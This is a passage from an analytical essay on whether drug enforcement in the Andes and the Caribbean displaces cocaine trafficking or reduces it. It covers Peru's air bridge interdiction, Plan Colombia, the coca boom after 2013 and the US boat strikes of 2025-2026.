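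The return of cocaine to the Caribbean when enforcement eased would also be good evidence that enforcement had pushed it out. American spending on interdiction between South America and the border fell from about $1 billion in 1992 to $570 million in 1995, and Caribbean smuggling did revive. But Mexico was easing enforcement at the same time, which makes the revival harder to interpret. From 1993 it refused most American drug aid, and its cocaine seizures fell from an average of more than 45 tonnes a year to about 30. Colombians may also have returned to the islands because Mexican traffickers demanded half of each load.

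Smugglers' prices could be better evidence than seizures for telling these causes apart. If the Florida crackdown drove the trade away, the cost of moving a kilo through the Caribbean should have risen before the traffic shifted. If Mexican smugglers attracted it by offering a better service, their fees should have been falling or losses on their route should have been low from the start. Bonner's remark that Mexico was the more expensive route suggests that the crackdown drove the shift, but he gave no figures. A comparison would need account books from both routes, beginning before 1982, but the Sylmar figures cover only 89 days of 1989.

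## The case that displacement is partial: air interdiction and the move of coca to Colombia

Nobody counted how much cocaine trafficking moved from Florida to Mexico, but the US State Department estimated each year how much land in the Andes grew coca. By its figures, coca growing collapsed in Peru in the late 1990s and expanded in Colombia by almost the same area. In those years the United States was helping Peru's air force shoot down planes that carried coca paste between the two countries. *Squeezing the balloon?* (Friesendorf, 2005) concludes that this apparent balloon effect was due partly to the air campaign and partly to several events that had little to do with it.

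Displacement can be partial in amount, when only some of an activity reappears elsewhere. It can also be partial in cause, when all of the activity may reappear but partly for reasons other than enforcement. The State Department's figures are evidence about the amount, while Friesendorf focuses mainly on the causes.

### The air bridge

In the late 1980s, two to five small planes landed each day on hidden airstrips in Peru, sometimes for only ten minutes. Each picked up 800 to 2,500 pounds of coca paste and flew it to laboratories in Colombia. Traffickers paid the Peruvian security forces $3,000 to $8,000 per load and paid the same amount to Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla army. By mid-1992, about twenty planes a day were making the trip.

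American planners hoped that if they cut this link, Peruvian coca would lose its buyers, its price would fall and farmers would stop growing it. Colombian laboratories would then run short of paste and cocaine would become more expensive in the United States. American radar stations and surveillance aircraft looked for suspicious flights and passed their positions to the local air force. Its pilots ordered the planes to land and could shoot down those that ignored warnings.

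The Air Bridge Denial Program ran from the late 1980s to 2001 with several interruptions. In April 1992 the Peruvian air force fired on an American surveillance plane and killed a crewman, and the United States suspended its flights over Peru until September. In May 1994 the United States stopped sharing flight intelligence with Colombia because officials feared lawsuits if an ally shot down a plane not involved in trafficking. That December the Clinton administration protected them from liability, and the main phase began in 1995. The program ended in April 2001, after the Peruvian air force shot down a plane carrying an American missionary family and killed a woman and her baby daughter.

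The main phase quickly affected Peruvian farmers. Between January and September 1995, the price of a kilo of leaf in the Upper Huallaga Valley, the country's main coca region, fell from $3 to $0.40, and that of a kilo of paste from $850 to $100.

### Friesendorf's explanation

Friesendorf complains that writers who cite the balloon effect seldom explain how pressure in one country leads a farmer in another to plant coca. In his account, displacement requires selective pressure, a flexible drug industry, weak states and a good deal of chance.

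Until the mid-1990s, American pressure concentrated on the Upper Huallaga and left other Peruvian valleys fairly undisturbed. Smugglers could also fly more safely during each suspension. When someone at a military conference in 1988 asked whether the State Department had a strategy for the Andes, the official in charge of drug policy replied, "We have no strategy; we just operate!" Ten years later, planners believed they had largely destroyed the air bridge, and they moved surveillance planes from Peru to Colombia.

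The industry was flexible because it consisted of many groups with many possible routes. Pilots flew at night, below the radar or close to large airliners. Some smugglers took paste by road or river to airstrips near the Brazilian border. Peruvians and Bolivians also started to make finished cocaine instead of selling paste to Colombians. Cocaine's share of the coca products that police seized in Bolivia rose from 9 percent in 1994 to 61 percent in 1995. Part of the trade therefore stayed in Peru and Bolivia but shifted to a later stage of production, which figures on coca fields do not show.

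The states were weak in that they did not control their territory or officials. Peru had almost 400 airfields in the early 1990s, 80 of which were outside government control. In Colombia, air traffic controllers apparently warned smugglers about interdiction flights.

The role of chance is a difficulty for this explanation, because an account that allows for any unforeseen event can fit almost any outcome. Friesendorf anticipates the objection and answers that leaving chance out would make displacement look more orderly than it is. That is a fair defence of his history, but the role of chance limits how well his account can predict where a trade will go next.

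### What the risk did to pilots' fees

Pilots' fees are the best evidence that the air campaign changed smugglers' calculations. Friesendorf reports that a pilot asked for about $30,000 to fly a load from Peru to Colombia in 1994 and about $180,000 in 1997. An American official told Congress in 1996 that the cost of shipment had risen fivefold, which is roughly consistent with those fees.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the American military, tried to calculate the risk behind such fees. Its analysts estimated that operations between 1989 and 1995 had seldom stopped more than 2.5 percent of known smuggling flights. From March to November 1995, by their count, the Peruvians stopped an average of 13 percent and deterred another 64 percent. The analysts then considered a pilot who expected to make six flights, the average for smugglers in federal prisons. With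 an 88 percent chance of surviving each flight, the pilot would have a 46 percent chance of surviving all six. At the earlier interdiction rate, it would have been 86 percent.

Friesendorf quotes this estimate but warns against relying on it. Scholars who reviewed IDA's work on drugs accused it of starting with a conclusion instead of data, and he doubts that anyone can count secret flights so precisely. If half of all flights escaped notice, the true interdiction rate would have been about 6 percent, and a pilot's chance of surviving six flights would have been 69 percent. The calculation also treats every interception as a death, although the Peruvians forced some planes to land. Official counts of the planes stopped also differed. In January 1996 the American military reported that one operation had shot down 27, and three months later the defence secretary put the number shot down or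 intercepted at 12.

The 46 percent is therefore useful mainly to illustrate how a modest risk adds up over a pilot's career. When Peru stopped shooting at planes for more than a month, starting in late November 1995, smuggling flights reportedly rose sharply. That would provide the kind of test with a known date that is missing for Florida, but this report also comes from IDA.

The fees may also explain why the campaign could move coca without making cocaine scarce. An extra $150,000 a load added between $130 and $410 to the cost of each kilo of paste. That was a large increase in a valley where a kilo had cost $850 at the start of 1995, and it gave Colombian buyers a good reason to look for coca closer to home. But it was small compared with the US price of a kilo of cocaine, which stayed fairly stable in the late 1990s. Aziani (2026), in a review of the economist Peter Reuter's work, describes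 enforcement as a "stochastic tax", a cost that hits traffickers at random.

### The displacement ratio

The hectare figures that Friesendorf takes from the State Department make it possible to calculate a displacement ratio for each year after 1995:

| Year | Peru | Colombia | Both countries | Ratio since 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 115,300 | 50,900 | 166,200 | – |
| 1996 | 94,400 | 57,200 | 151,600 | 0.30 |
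| 1997 | 68,800 | 79,500 | 148,300 | 0.62 |
| 1998 | 51,000 | 101,800 | 152,800 | 0.79 |
| 1999 | 38,700 | 122,500 | 161,200 | 0.93 |
| 2000 | 34,100 | 136,200 | 170,300 | 1.05 |

By 2000 Peru had lost 81,200 hectares of coca and Colombia had gained 85,300. Colombia's gain was 1.05 times Peru's loss, or slightly more than full replacement.

Replacement took most of five years, however, and in the meantime the two countries together had less coca than in 1995. The annual shortfalls from 1996 to 1999 add up to the equivalent of about 51,000 hectares cultivated for one year, which could have produced around 200 tonnes of cocaine at the yields of the time. The loss was real, but it averaged about 50 tonnes a year in a trade of several hundred tonnes a year.

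A ratio above 1 is suspicious because farmers who are only replacing lost coca would not need to plant more than was lost. Colombia may also have been replacing coca from Bolivia, where cultivation fell by half between 1998 and 2001 as President Hugo Banzer's government destroyed the crop. If Bolivia had lost 20,000 hectares by 2000, the ratio for all three countries would be 0.84.

Colombian coca was also growing before the main phase began, from 37,100 hectares in 1992 to 50,900 in 1995. If it had kept growing by the same 4,600 hectares a year without the air campaign, 23,000 hectares of the later gain would not count as displacement. Excluding them lowers the ratio for Peru and Colombia to 0.77, or 0.62 with the Bolivian loss included. But some of the early growth may have been a response to the first interdiction operations, in which case subtracting it is a mistake.

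Adjusting for yields raises the ratio instead. A hectare of coca produced roughly 3.5 kilos of cocaine in Peru in 1989 and about 4.3 kilos in Colombia before 2000. If both figures held throughout, the ratio measured in cocaine rather than land would be about 1.3. Reasonable assumptions therefore give ratios from 0.6 to 1.3, and the near-perfect match in the raw figures is partly luck.

### Other reasons for the move

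Even a ratio of exactly 1 would show only that coca declined in one country while it spread in another. Many other things could have caused either change.

In 1991 a fungus, *Fusarium oxysporum*, appeared in Peru's coca fields and soon destroyed an estimated 30 percent of the crop in the Upper Huallaga. Farmers planted in other valleys, and by 1994 the Upper Huallaga grew only 27 percent of Peru's coca. Colombian buyers had to fly to more scattered places, and some may have decided that Peruvian supplies were no longer reliable. But a shortage of leaf should have raised its price, which instead collapsed in 1995. Friesendorf makes the same point about eradication and exhausted soil. Falling prices and shrinking fields suggest that Peru had lost buyers, which was the aim of the air campaign.

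Peru could also have lost buyers because the main Cali leaders were arrested between June and August 1995, in the middle of the price collapse. Many of the small firms that succeeded them had no planes or contacts in Peru, so they got Colombian peasants to plant coca. These firms would have needed Colombian leaf even if flights over Peru had been safe. Monthly prices could help separate the effect of the arrests from that of air interdiction, because the arrests could not have caused a collapse that was mostly over by June. If the arrests mattered, the campaign against the cartel leaders also helped move coca growing to Colombia.

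Shining Path declined after Peruvian police captured its leader, Abimael Guzmán, in September 1992. Until then the army had opposed destroying coca because it expected that to drive farmers to the guerrillas. In the second half of the 1990s the government destroyed tens of thousands of hectares, so some of the decline in Peru's coca came from eradication rather than from a loss of buyers. An improving economy also made coffee and other legal crops more attractive.

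Colombia's guerrillas were growing stronger, and coca spread especially in areas under the FARC. The FARC taxed the fields and often fired at the aircraft that sprayed them. Colombia was spraying more coca than ever, yet it had about two and a half times as much coca in 1998 as in 1992. A lack of American attention therefore does not fully explain the growth.

Friesendorf concludes that air interdiction was a necessary but not sufficient condition for the displacement that occurred, although he thinks some coca would have moved without the programme, more slowly and less intensively. His conclusion seems right, since the pilots' fees and the price collapse are hard to explain if the campaign had no effect. However, the evidence does not show what share of Colombia's 85,300 new hectares the campaign caused.

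### Reuter on the balloon metaphor

The LSE IDEAS essay collection *Ending the Drug Wars* contains both a strong version of the balloon argument and scepticism about it. Daniel Mejía and Pascual Restrepo argue that the region's few successes against drugs only moved the problem. After Colombia turned to interdiction in 2007, they write, coca began returning to Peru and Bolivia, laboratories moved to Venezuela and Ecuador, and traffickers shifted their bases to Mexico and Central America.

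Reuter, who helped build the 1988 simulation of smuggling routes, considers the metaphor an oversimplification. According to InSight Crime's summary of his essay, he argues that nobody has reliable figures on how much cocaine follows a given route or how hard a given country is trying to stop it. Without both, it is hard to tell whether a change in one caused a change in the other. Smugglers also choose countries for reasons unrelated to interdiction, such as closeness to producers or buyers, a shared language and corrupt officials.

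Reuter applies this to the claim that President Felipe Calderón's offensive against Mexican traffickers drove the trade into Central America. Criminal groups expanded there, but Mexico remained the main point from which cocaine entered the United States, so he sees the change more as an expansion than a move. Because Central America gained activity without Mexico losing a similar amount, the rise there is a poor measure of what the offensive displaced.

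Reuter does accept one case of displacement. In the early 2000s, Dutch authorities began searching every passenger who arrived in Amsterdam from the Netherlands Antilles, islands near Venezuela. They caught more couriers at first, and then the number dropped sharply. At about the same time, authorities noticed a surge of cocaine reaching Europe through West Africa, particularly Guinea-Bissau. The cocaine on both routes left South America from Venezuela. This is better evidence than most, because the measure was specific and the same exporters could plausibly have used both routes. But it doesn't show what proportion of the trade moved, because the number of couriers caught in Amsterdam is a poor guide to how many tonnes went to Africa.

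Watching America, a site that translates foreign commentary, quotes Reuter's conclusion that the balloon effect is "not perhaps as universal as claimed" but real enough for governments to consider the effects on other countries before a major crackdown. In another paper, *Can Production and Trafficking of Illicit Drugs be Reduced or Merely Shifted?*, Reuter notes that a small number of poor countries had produced most of the world's cocaine and heroin for 25 years. Under decades of pressure, coca moved between Peru, Bolivia and Colombia rather than spreading across the tropics, which suggests that production can move to fewer places than the balloon metaphor implies.

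### Displacement that leaves less harm

Windle and Farrell distinguish ten types of displacement and argue that it is usually less extensive and less harmful than critics claim. If a crackdown will move part of the trade anyway, they want governments to try to delay traffickers and steer them towards places where they do less damage.

Some crackdowns even reduce offending outside the places they target. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of red-light cameras in Strathclyde, Scotland, where fewer drivers ran the lights both at junctions with cameras and at others nearby. But the Center adds that in a smaller city the benefit might fade as drivers learned where the cameras were. Traffickers have much stronger reasons than drivers to learn where the police are.

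The coca figures show the delay, with four years of reduced planting. Steering the trade somewhere less harmful is much harder than delaying it. Peru gained from losing its coca, but the crop moved into areas of Colombia where it funded an existing war, and Friesendorf thinks the move made that conflict harder to end. The Dutch searches may similarly have sent cocaine through Guinea-Bissau, which was far less able to resist traffickers than the Netherlands. Traffickers look for places where the state is weak, and their money often does the most damage there.

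The argument for partial displacement works better for changes in how traffickers behave, such as the end of the bombings after Escobar's death. Nearly all of the cocaine trade, by weight, passed to his successors, but the change greatly reduced the harm to Colombians.

### A simulation of smugglers and patrols

Better data on routes might resolve some of Reuter's doubts, but smugglers keep their routes secret. In *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019) tried to work around this with NarcoLogic, a computer model of Central America. They used it to test whether simple rules for traffickers and patrols could reproduce the spread of smuggling through the region up to 2014.

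In the model, two large organisations choose which places to move cocaine north through. Local transport groups in those places buy shipments and sell them on. A kilo costs $4,500 in Panama and gains $4.46 in value with every kilometre. Long journeys with few stops are the most profitable because fewer people share the money, but they are also the easiest to intercept. A single interdiction force chooses which stretches of route to police each month and seizes all of any shipment that crosses one.

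Traffickers learn from experience. If a route has had *s* seizures in *m* months, a local group estimates the monthly risk of seizure as (*s* + 2) / (*m* + 2.5). The estimate starts at 80 percent and falls to 24 percent after ten months with one seizure. An organisation opens new places when its losses in a month exceed a set share of its best profit margin. Otherwise, it drops the riskiest places and concentrates on the rest.

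The simulated traffickers first used direct routes to the northern countries. As they lost shipments, they moved to shorter, less profitable stages further south, much as real smugglers did after the early 2000s. When Magliocca and colleagues increased the patrols' capacity, the patrols seized more cocaine by weight. But the total value of the seizures did not rise significantly above the baseline, and the number of places the traffickers used did not fall.

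The researchers conclude that interdiction made trafficking as widespread as it is. Their model supports part of this claim by showing that seizures alone could produce the observed spread. But the risk of seizure is also the main thing in the model that can drive traffickers off a profitable route, and other possible causes, such as changes of government, are left out. The researchers also took the total amount of cocaine entering the region from American government estimates, so more interdiction could not reduce the supply in their model. The model can therefore show where traffickers would go, but not how much of the trade would survive the move.

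Magliocca and colleagues also ran the model without the large organisations, leaving each local group to decide for itself. Those groups sent nothing through some remote areas that real smugglers used, because none of them could see the risks across the whole network. This suggests that a trade without large organisations might be slower to find new routes, whereas Kenney argues that small groups adapt faster. But the researchers were testing which version fitted the records better, not the effect of arresting leaders, so the result is only indirect evidence about the kingpin strategy.

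### The boat strikes of 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025 the United States has been running a much deadlier campaign at sea, destroying boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the government accuses of carrying drugs. *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) reports that US forces had destroyed at least 81 vessels by 1 December 2026. *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (Inquisitr, 2026) cites a lower death toll of 246 from the Associated Press, which adds that the government has offered little evidence that the dead were "narcoterrorists". *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the legality of the strikes is still in dispute.

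President Trump claimed that drug trafficking by sea to the United States had fallen 98 percent by January 2026. Doherty (2026), in *United States Bets on Failing Tactic by Resuming Strikes*, argues that seizures by American border agencies do not support this claim. Seizures alone are weak evidence, but prices do not support the claim either. Oyer (2026), in *Drug cartels adapt as US boat strikes fail to curb cocaine, fentanyl*, found that prices were stable in June and that allies had become reluctant to share intelligence.

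The Washington Post's *Deadly U.S. boat strikes have failed to curb cocaine supply* (2026) describes a DEA assessment that the strikes have not reduced the amount of cocaine entering the United States. The strikes have led traffickers to change their tactics and, the newspaper reports, have also undermined traditional investigations. Curaçao Chronicle's *U.S. Drug Boat Campaign Disrupts Routes but Fails to Stop Cocaine Flow* summarises the changes as a move to larger vessels, aircraft and other routes.

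If the DEA is right, smugglers replaced nearly everything they lost on the routes under attack, and the ratio is close to 1. Nobody can calculate it from public evidence, because nobody has published how much cocaine the small boats used to carry or how much now travels by other means. The campaign has also been irregular. The military paused for two months before resuming in late August, and the strike of 30 November was the first it had disclosed in more than a month. Smugglers in Peru used similar gaps to fly. A fall in American imports would not necessarily mean a smaller trade either, because *InSight Crime’s 2025 Cocaine Seizure Round-Up* (Cavalari, Manjarrés and colleagues, 2026) describes growing markets in Asia and Oceania.

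### When displacement should be large

In a simple supply-and-demand model, the displacement ratio depends roughly on how strongly suppliers elsewhere and buyers respond to price. Suppose that enforcement removes some cocaine from the market and the price rises until supply and demand balance again. If each extra dollar per kilo brings in *s* kilos from other places and reduces purchases by *d* kilos, the ratio is *s* / (*s* + *d*). If suppliers elsewhere add 9 kilos for every kilo that buyers give up, the ratio is 0.9. The lost cocaine is fully replaced only if buyers ignore the price or suppliers elsewhere can expand without charging more.

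For coca leaf, the ratio should eventually be close to 1. Leaf is such a small part of the street price that if leaf prices doubled, users would hardly notice, but farmers with spare land would have a strong incentive to plant more. The ratio would be lower if dealers mark up by a percentage instead of a fixed sum.

The formula leaves out time, which matters to a government that wants a few quieter years. Peru's coca took about five years to reappear in Colombia, because farmers had to clear land and wait for new bushes to mature. Smugglers who already own boats and know other routes can switch much faster. So a crackdown on a single route should displace trafficking quickly and almost completely, especially if the crackdown is intermittent.

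Displacement should be smaller when moving is expensive relative to the profit, when few other places are suitable, when pressure also covers those places and lasts, or when moving means losing contacts that are hard to replace. The coca trade of the 1990s met few of these conditions, although the United States was by then supporting action against it in Peru, Bolivia and Colombia at the same time. Coca declined in Peru and Bolivia, whose governments had gained enough control of the countryside to destroy it, and spread in Colombia, where armed groups were taking control from the state.

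## Did cocaine supply fall? Plan Colombia and the years after it

Cocaine prices in the United States fell for most of the 1980s and 1990s, but they rose briefly twice, each time during a crackdown in the Andes. The evidence is the prices undercover agents paid, adjusted for purity. The street price of a pure gram rose by roughly a quarter to a half in the year after Luis Carlos Galán was murdered in August 1989, while Colombian forces were raiding laboratories and hunting the Medellín leaders. Most of that increase disappeared within about eighteen months. The 1995 rise was smaller, and prices were falling again in 1996.

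The usual explanation for the first price rise is the crackdown in Colombia. American agents also seized 21 tons of cocaine at Sylmar that September, but with imports of 300 to 525 tonnes a year, that was only two to four weeks' supply, too little to keep prices up for a year. Coca leaf became cheaper in Bolivia at about this time. Cheaper leaf and more expensive cocaine suggest a blockage somewhere between the farmer and the American buyer, which is consistent with the crackdown because Colombians did most of the refining.

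The causes of the 1995 price rise are harder to separate, because Peru was shooting down smugglers' planes in the same months that Colombia arrested the Cali leaders. IDA, the military research institute that calculated the pilots' risks, credited air interdiction. Its critics disagreed, and an analyst who looks for a police operation near every price rise will usually find one. The higher cost of flying was too small to explain the rise directly. Even an increase of $20 a gram comes to $20,000 a kilo, about fifty times the highest estimate of what the pilots' new fees added per kilo. Either dealers marked up their costs by a percentage or cocaine was scarce for a while.

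### A plan against guerrillas and drugs

Plan Colombia was an attempt to make such a shortage last. President Andrés Pastrana announced it in September 1999, when the FARC was at its strongest and Colombia had become the world's largest grower of coca. According to GAO's *Plan Colombia* (2008), the government aimed to halve the production of illegal drugs, mainly cocaine, within six years and to take back territory from guerrillas and paramilitaries.

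The United States has given Colombia nearly $15 billion since 2000 under the plan and its successors, according to *Demilitarizing Counternarcotics*, a brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. About two-thirds of the money went to the army and police. The military share was 80 percent under Pastrana, and most of it paid for the war against the FARC and a smaller guerrilla army, the ELN.

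That war went well for the government. Vélez-Navarro (2023), in *Unpacking the Accomplishments of Drug Prohibitionism*, reports that Colombia's homicide rate fell from about 66 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 36 in 2008. Kidnappings fell from 3,572 to 437, and massacres from 236 to 37. Vélez-Navarro argues that these figures reflect the decline of the insurgency and do not show that the drug business became less violent. Guerrillas kidnapped people to pay for their war, so driving them out of the countryside should reduce kidnappings however much cocaine Colombia exports.

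The Quincy Institute likewise judges the military aid a failure against drugs but arguably a success against the guerrillas, since it weakened the FARC enough to bring its commanders into peace talks. Security also improved because tens of thousands of paramilitaries disarmed in the same years and Colombia spent heavily on its own forces. Those forces also unlawfully killed more civilians than ever before. Still, the plan did much of what Pastrana had promised on security, but not on cocaine.

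### Half the coca, most of the cocaine

Until 2007 Colombia fought coca mainly by using police aircraft to spray the fields with glyphosate, a common weedkiller. The Quincy Institute reports that the area under coca fell by 50 percent between 2000 and 2008. But potential production fell only 14 percent by UN figures, and rose 4 percent by American ones.

The 50 percent fall is a UN estimate, and American analysts did not find it. Their data, GAO reported, showed coca up about 15 percent between 2000 and 2006 and cocaine up about 4 percent. To compare the UN's figure for land with the American figure for cocaine makes Colombian growers look more productive than either agency thought they were. When each set is taken separately, the two imply opposite changes in yield:

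| | UN figures, 2000–2008 | US figures, 2000–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under coca | –50% | +15% |
| Potential production | –14% | +4% |
| Implied cocaine per hectare | +72% | –10% |

According to the UN, growers made up for most of the land they lost by getting more from the rest. Yield estimates for the years before 2000 and for 2005–2008 roughly support this. They imply a 56 percent increase, so halving the land would have reduced output by 22 percent. Farmers planted more densely and learned to cut bushes back right after a spraying so that they would sprout again. Some of the improvement would probably have come anyway, since many Colombian growers had taken up coca only in the 1990s and were still learning.

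In the American account, growers became less productive. According to Colombia Reports, GAO attributed the decline to eradication, which had forced farmers to scatter their fields and so lowered yields. The two sides may disagree partly because they measured differently. American analysts were enlarging the area they searched in those years, so some of the extra 15 percent may be coca they had previously missed, and remote plots could well be poorer than average. The UN based its yield figures on occasional field surveys, so they could reflect an improvement years late.

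In both versions, Colombia fell far short of halving its cocaine production. According to GAO, it did halve production of heroin, a much smaller trade.

Spraying was also an expensive way to keep cocaine from buyers. The Quincy Institute cites research that found eradication cost 3.4 times as much as interdiction for the same reduction in the amount of cocaine reaching consumer countries. Traffickers can replace destroyed coca leaf cheaply, but when finished cocaine is seized, they also lose the money they spent on refining and transport.

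From 2007 Colombia relied more on teams that pulled up coca bushes by hand. An uprooted bush cannot sprout again, but the work was slow, and armed groups laid mines in the fields and ambushed the teams. The best results came in La Macarena, an old FARC stronghold, where the government sent police and built roads before it removed the coca. The Quincy Institute finds that potential production tended to be lower in years with more manual eradication, and that non-military aid was the factor most closely associated with less coca. Both associations are weak evidence because they rest on about 25 yearly figures from a period when many policies were changing at once.

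### The shortage of 2006–2009

In 2006 the government shifted its priorities from coca fields to finished cocaine and the laboratories that made it. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2019), in *Scarcity without Leviathan*, report that seizures in Colombia rose from 127 tonnes that year to 203 tonnes in 2009. They estimate that net supply, meaning potential production minus seizures, fell from 522 tonnes to 200. In the United States the price of a pure gram rose from about $135 to about $185 for purchases of two grams or less, and from $40 to $68 for purchases of 10 to 50 grams.

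This is the best evidence that pressure in Colombia can make cocaine scarcer for years rather than months. Under a strict balloon effect, production elsewhere would have filled the gap and American prices would have stayed roughly unchanged.

Seizures account for only part of the fall in supply. They rose by 76 tonnes, while net supply fell by 322. The other 246 tonnes come from a lower estimate of production, which fell from 649 tonnes to 403 by the same figures. Analysts calculate potential production from the crop, so destroying a laboratory does not lower the estimate. Colombia must have had less coca, or coca that yielded less. Manual eradication probably caused some of the fall that Castillo and colleagues attribute to interdiction, although farmers may also have planted less because their buyers were losing so much cocaine.

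The price rise also looks small for such a large shortage. Castillo and colleagues assume that demand for cocaine is inelastic, meaning that purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. If a 10 percent price rise reduces purchases by about 5 percent, the 37 percent rise on the street would have reduced American consumption by about 15 percent, while Colombia's net supply supposedly fell by 62 percent. Stocks of cocaine already on the way could have covered some of the difference for a time, and the estimate may overstate the fall in supply. Displacement probably explains part of the difference too, since coca growing increased in Peru in the late 2000s.

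Other events could also have raised American prices. President Calderón began his offensive against Mexican traffickers in December 2006, and Europeans were buying more cocaine. Falling demand in the United States cannot explain the increase, because it would have lowered prices.

Reuter and colleagues assumed in 1988 that an extra dollar at the border adds a dollar or two to the street price. The two American prices fit that assumption well, at least for the last steps of the trade. Between 2006 and 2009, the price of a gram rose by $28 in the larger deals and by $50 in the smallest, so each extra dollar in the middle of the chain added about $1.80 at the end. If dealers had marked up by a fixed percentage, the street price would have risen by about $94.

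### The boom after 2013

Colombia's coca fields shrank from about 168,000 hectares in 2000 to 48,000 in 2013, according to Michigan Public's *The record-breaking cocaine boom* (2026). By 2017 they covered a record 171,000 hectares, a UN figure cited in *Good Incentives, Bad Timing* (Mejia, Prem and Vargas, 2019). A later GAO audit reported that cocaine production more than tripled between 2013 and 2017.

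One cause was a premature announcement in May 2014, when government and FARC negotiators at the peace talks promised a programme to help coca farmers change to other crops. Mejía, Prem and Vargas (2019), in *The Rise and Persistence of Illegal Crops*, call the announcement naive because it let farmers respond before the programme existed. Farmers realised that they would need to be growing coca to qualify for the payments, so some started planting it and others planted more.

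Gelvez and Angarita Serrano (2024), in *Incentives war*, estimate that the announcement added 791 hectares of coca per affected municipality, or 40,341 hectares in all. That is about a third of the increase between 2013 and 2017. They also estimate that the added coca made up 53 percent of the increase in the year after the announcement, which would mean that coca expanded by some 76,000 hectares in that year. This seems high, since it is well over half of the growth in all four years. Prem and Vargas (2023), in *The Rise and Persistence of Illegal Crops*, a later version of the earlier study, go further and say that the announcement offset almost twenty years of American-backed effort. But if the announcement caused only a third of the increase, most of that setback had other causes.

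*Coca's Return and the American Overdose Fallout* (Du, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on enforcement. Colombia stopped spraying coca with glyphosate from the air in 2015 because of fears that the chemical causes cancer. Then the FARC made peace in late 2016, and the armed groups that took over its territory encouraged farmers to plant coca.

The end of spraying and the FARC's exit can't have started the boom, because coca was already spreading in 2014. Spraying ended more than a year after the boom began, and the FARC left about three years after. These changes better explain why the boom continued. By 2022 Colombia had more than three times as much coca as in 2015, and the hope of a payment announced in 2014 can't explain planting so long afterward. The Colombian peso also lost much of its value against the dollar in 2014 and 2015, which made any crop sold for dollars more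 attractive.

The boom has raised world cocaine production far above its level in the cartels' time. *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture*, from the UN drug agency (UNODC), puts potential production in 2024 at 4,100 tonnes, with a range of 3,800 to 4,700, more than four times the 2014 figure. The area under coca almost tripled over the same period to a record 385,100 hectares, so the average hectare must have become at least a third more productive. It now yields about 10.6 kilos of cocaine, roughly two and a half times the Colombian figure from before 2000.

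These totals have the same weakness as the older ones. UNODC's estimate for 2023 was 3,708 tonnes, 34 percent more than the year before, but RTÉ's *Cocaine use and production hits record high* notes that some of the jump came from updated yield data. Yields had probably been rising for some time before the estimates reflected it. Growth in the world's coca area slowed from 35 percent in 2021 to 2 percent in 2024. Production still rose by about a tenth in 2024, almost entirely because of higher yields.

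There were 25 million cocaine users in 2023, but *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine*, from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe, warns that the growth in supply could soon exceed demand.

### Overdose deaths in the United States

If production had only moved around Colombia without changing the total, the boom should have had little effect on American users. Du and colleagues tested whether it caused deaths among them by comparing counties where cocaine was common before the boom with counties where it was not. A surge of cheap cocaine should do more harm where dealers and users are already in place, so deaths should have risen faster in those counties once the extra cocaine arrived.

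American overdose deaths rose immediately after the Colombian cocaine boom began. Du and colleagues attribute 1,000 to 1,500 additional American deaths a year in the late 2010s to the boom. Michigan Public reports that about 30,000 overdose deaths involved cocaine in 2023. The boom would therefore explain a small share of cocaine deaths, though that share is as large as the death toll of many disasters that governments spend billions to prevent.

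The obvious difficulty is fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin that spread through the American drug supply in the same years. Many people who died after taking cocaine had also taken fentanyl, sometimes without knowing it. If fentanyl happened to spread fastest in counties with a lot of cocaine, the economists would be attributing deaths to Colombia that fentanyl caused. Benjamin Hansen, one of the four economists, says the relationship persists when they count only deaths in which cocaine was the sole drug. That makes the result much more convincing, though not certain, since coroners do not always test for or record every drug.

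Other evidence fits the study's account. After 2015 the average cocaine seizure in the United States became much larger, while seizures of other drugs did not follow the same pattern, and cocaine prices fell. Hansen adds that people tend to learn to like cocaine by trying it, so a period of plentiful supply can create lasting demand. If that is right, even a temporary fall in supply has a lasting benefit, because some people who would have started using cocaine never do.

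Du and colleagues put the cost of the deaths at about $48,000 a year for each hectare of Colombian coca, or roughly $10 billion a year at the 2022 level of cultivation. Destroying one hectare would not necessarily save American users $48,000 a year, because the farmer may replant or another may plant more in Peru. With a displacement ratio of 0.6, destroying a hectare would reduce the world's coca by only 0.4 hectares and save about $19,000 a year. The estimate is a reason to value a real fall in supply, but it does not show how to achieve one.

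### The boom and the balloon effect

The world's coca total almost tripled after pressure on Colombia eased, which does not fit a strict balloon effect. If pressure had only pushed coca into Peru and Bolivia, easing it should only have drawn the coca back, leaving the total about the same.

*Colombia Coca Hits 261,000 Hectares* (Mann, 2026) gives the latest figure for Colombia. If that figure is for 2024, other countries grew about 124,000 hectares of coca that year. They had at most about 90,000 hectares in 2014, when the world total was little more than 130,000 and Colombia had at least 48,000. Even if they had lost all of their coca, that would not have offset Colombia's gain of more than 200,000 hectares since 2013, and in fact their total rose.

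The years of decline lead to a similar conclusion. Colombia lost about 120,000 hectares of coca between 2000 and 2013. Peru alone had 34,100 hectares in 2000 by American figures, so coca outside Colombia could have grown by at most about 56,000 hectares by 2014. The displacement ratio was therefore below a half, and counting Bolivia's coca in 2000 would lower it further. The calculation mixes UN and American estimates, but the error would have to be very large to bring the ratio up to 1. In the 1990s, by contrast, Colombia replaced nearly all the coca that Peru lost.

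Hansen concludes that pressure on producers can work, because traffickers, like other businesses, produce less when production becomes harder. The boom supports this conclusion, but the timing makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Farmers planted coca after the subsidy announcement because they expected the government to pay them, and they might have done so even if spraying had continued. Although the announcement was a mistake, it did not ease enforcement. The planting shows that growers respond to incentives, but it is weak evidence of how much coca the spraying had been preventing.

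Coca also spread in countries that had neither stopped spraying nor made peace with the FARC. The growth of markets in Europe and beyond most likely made the crop more attractive across the Andes. Growing demand cannot be the whole explanation, because it would have raised prices, and prices fell. But it could account for a good part of the increase that people attribute to Colombian policy.

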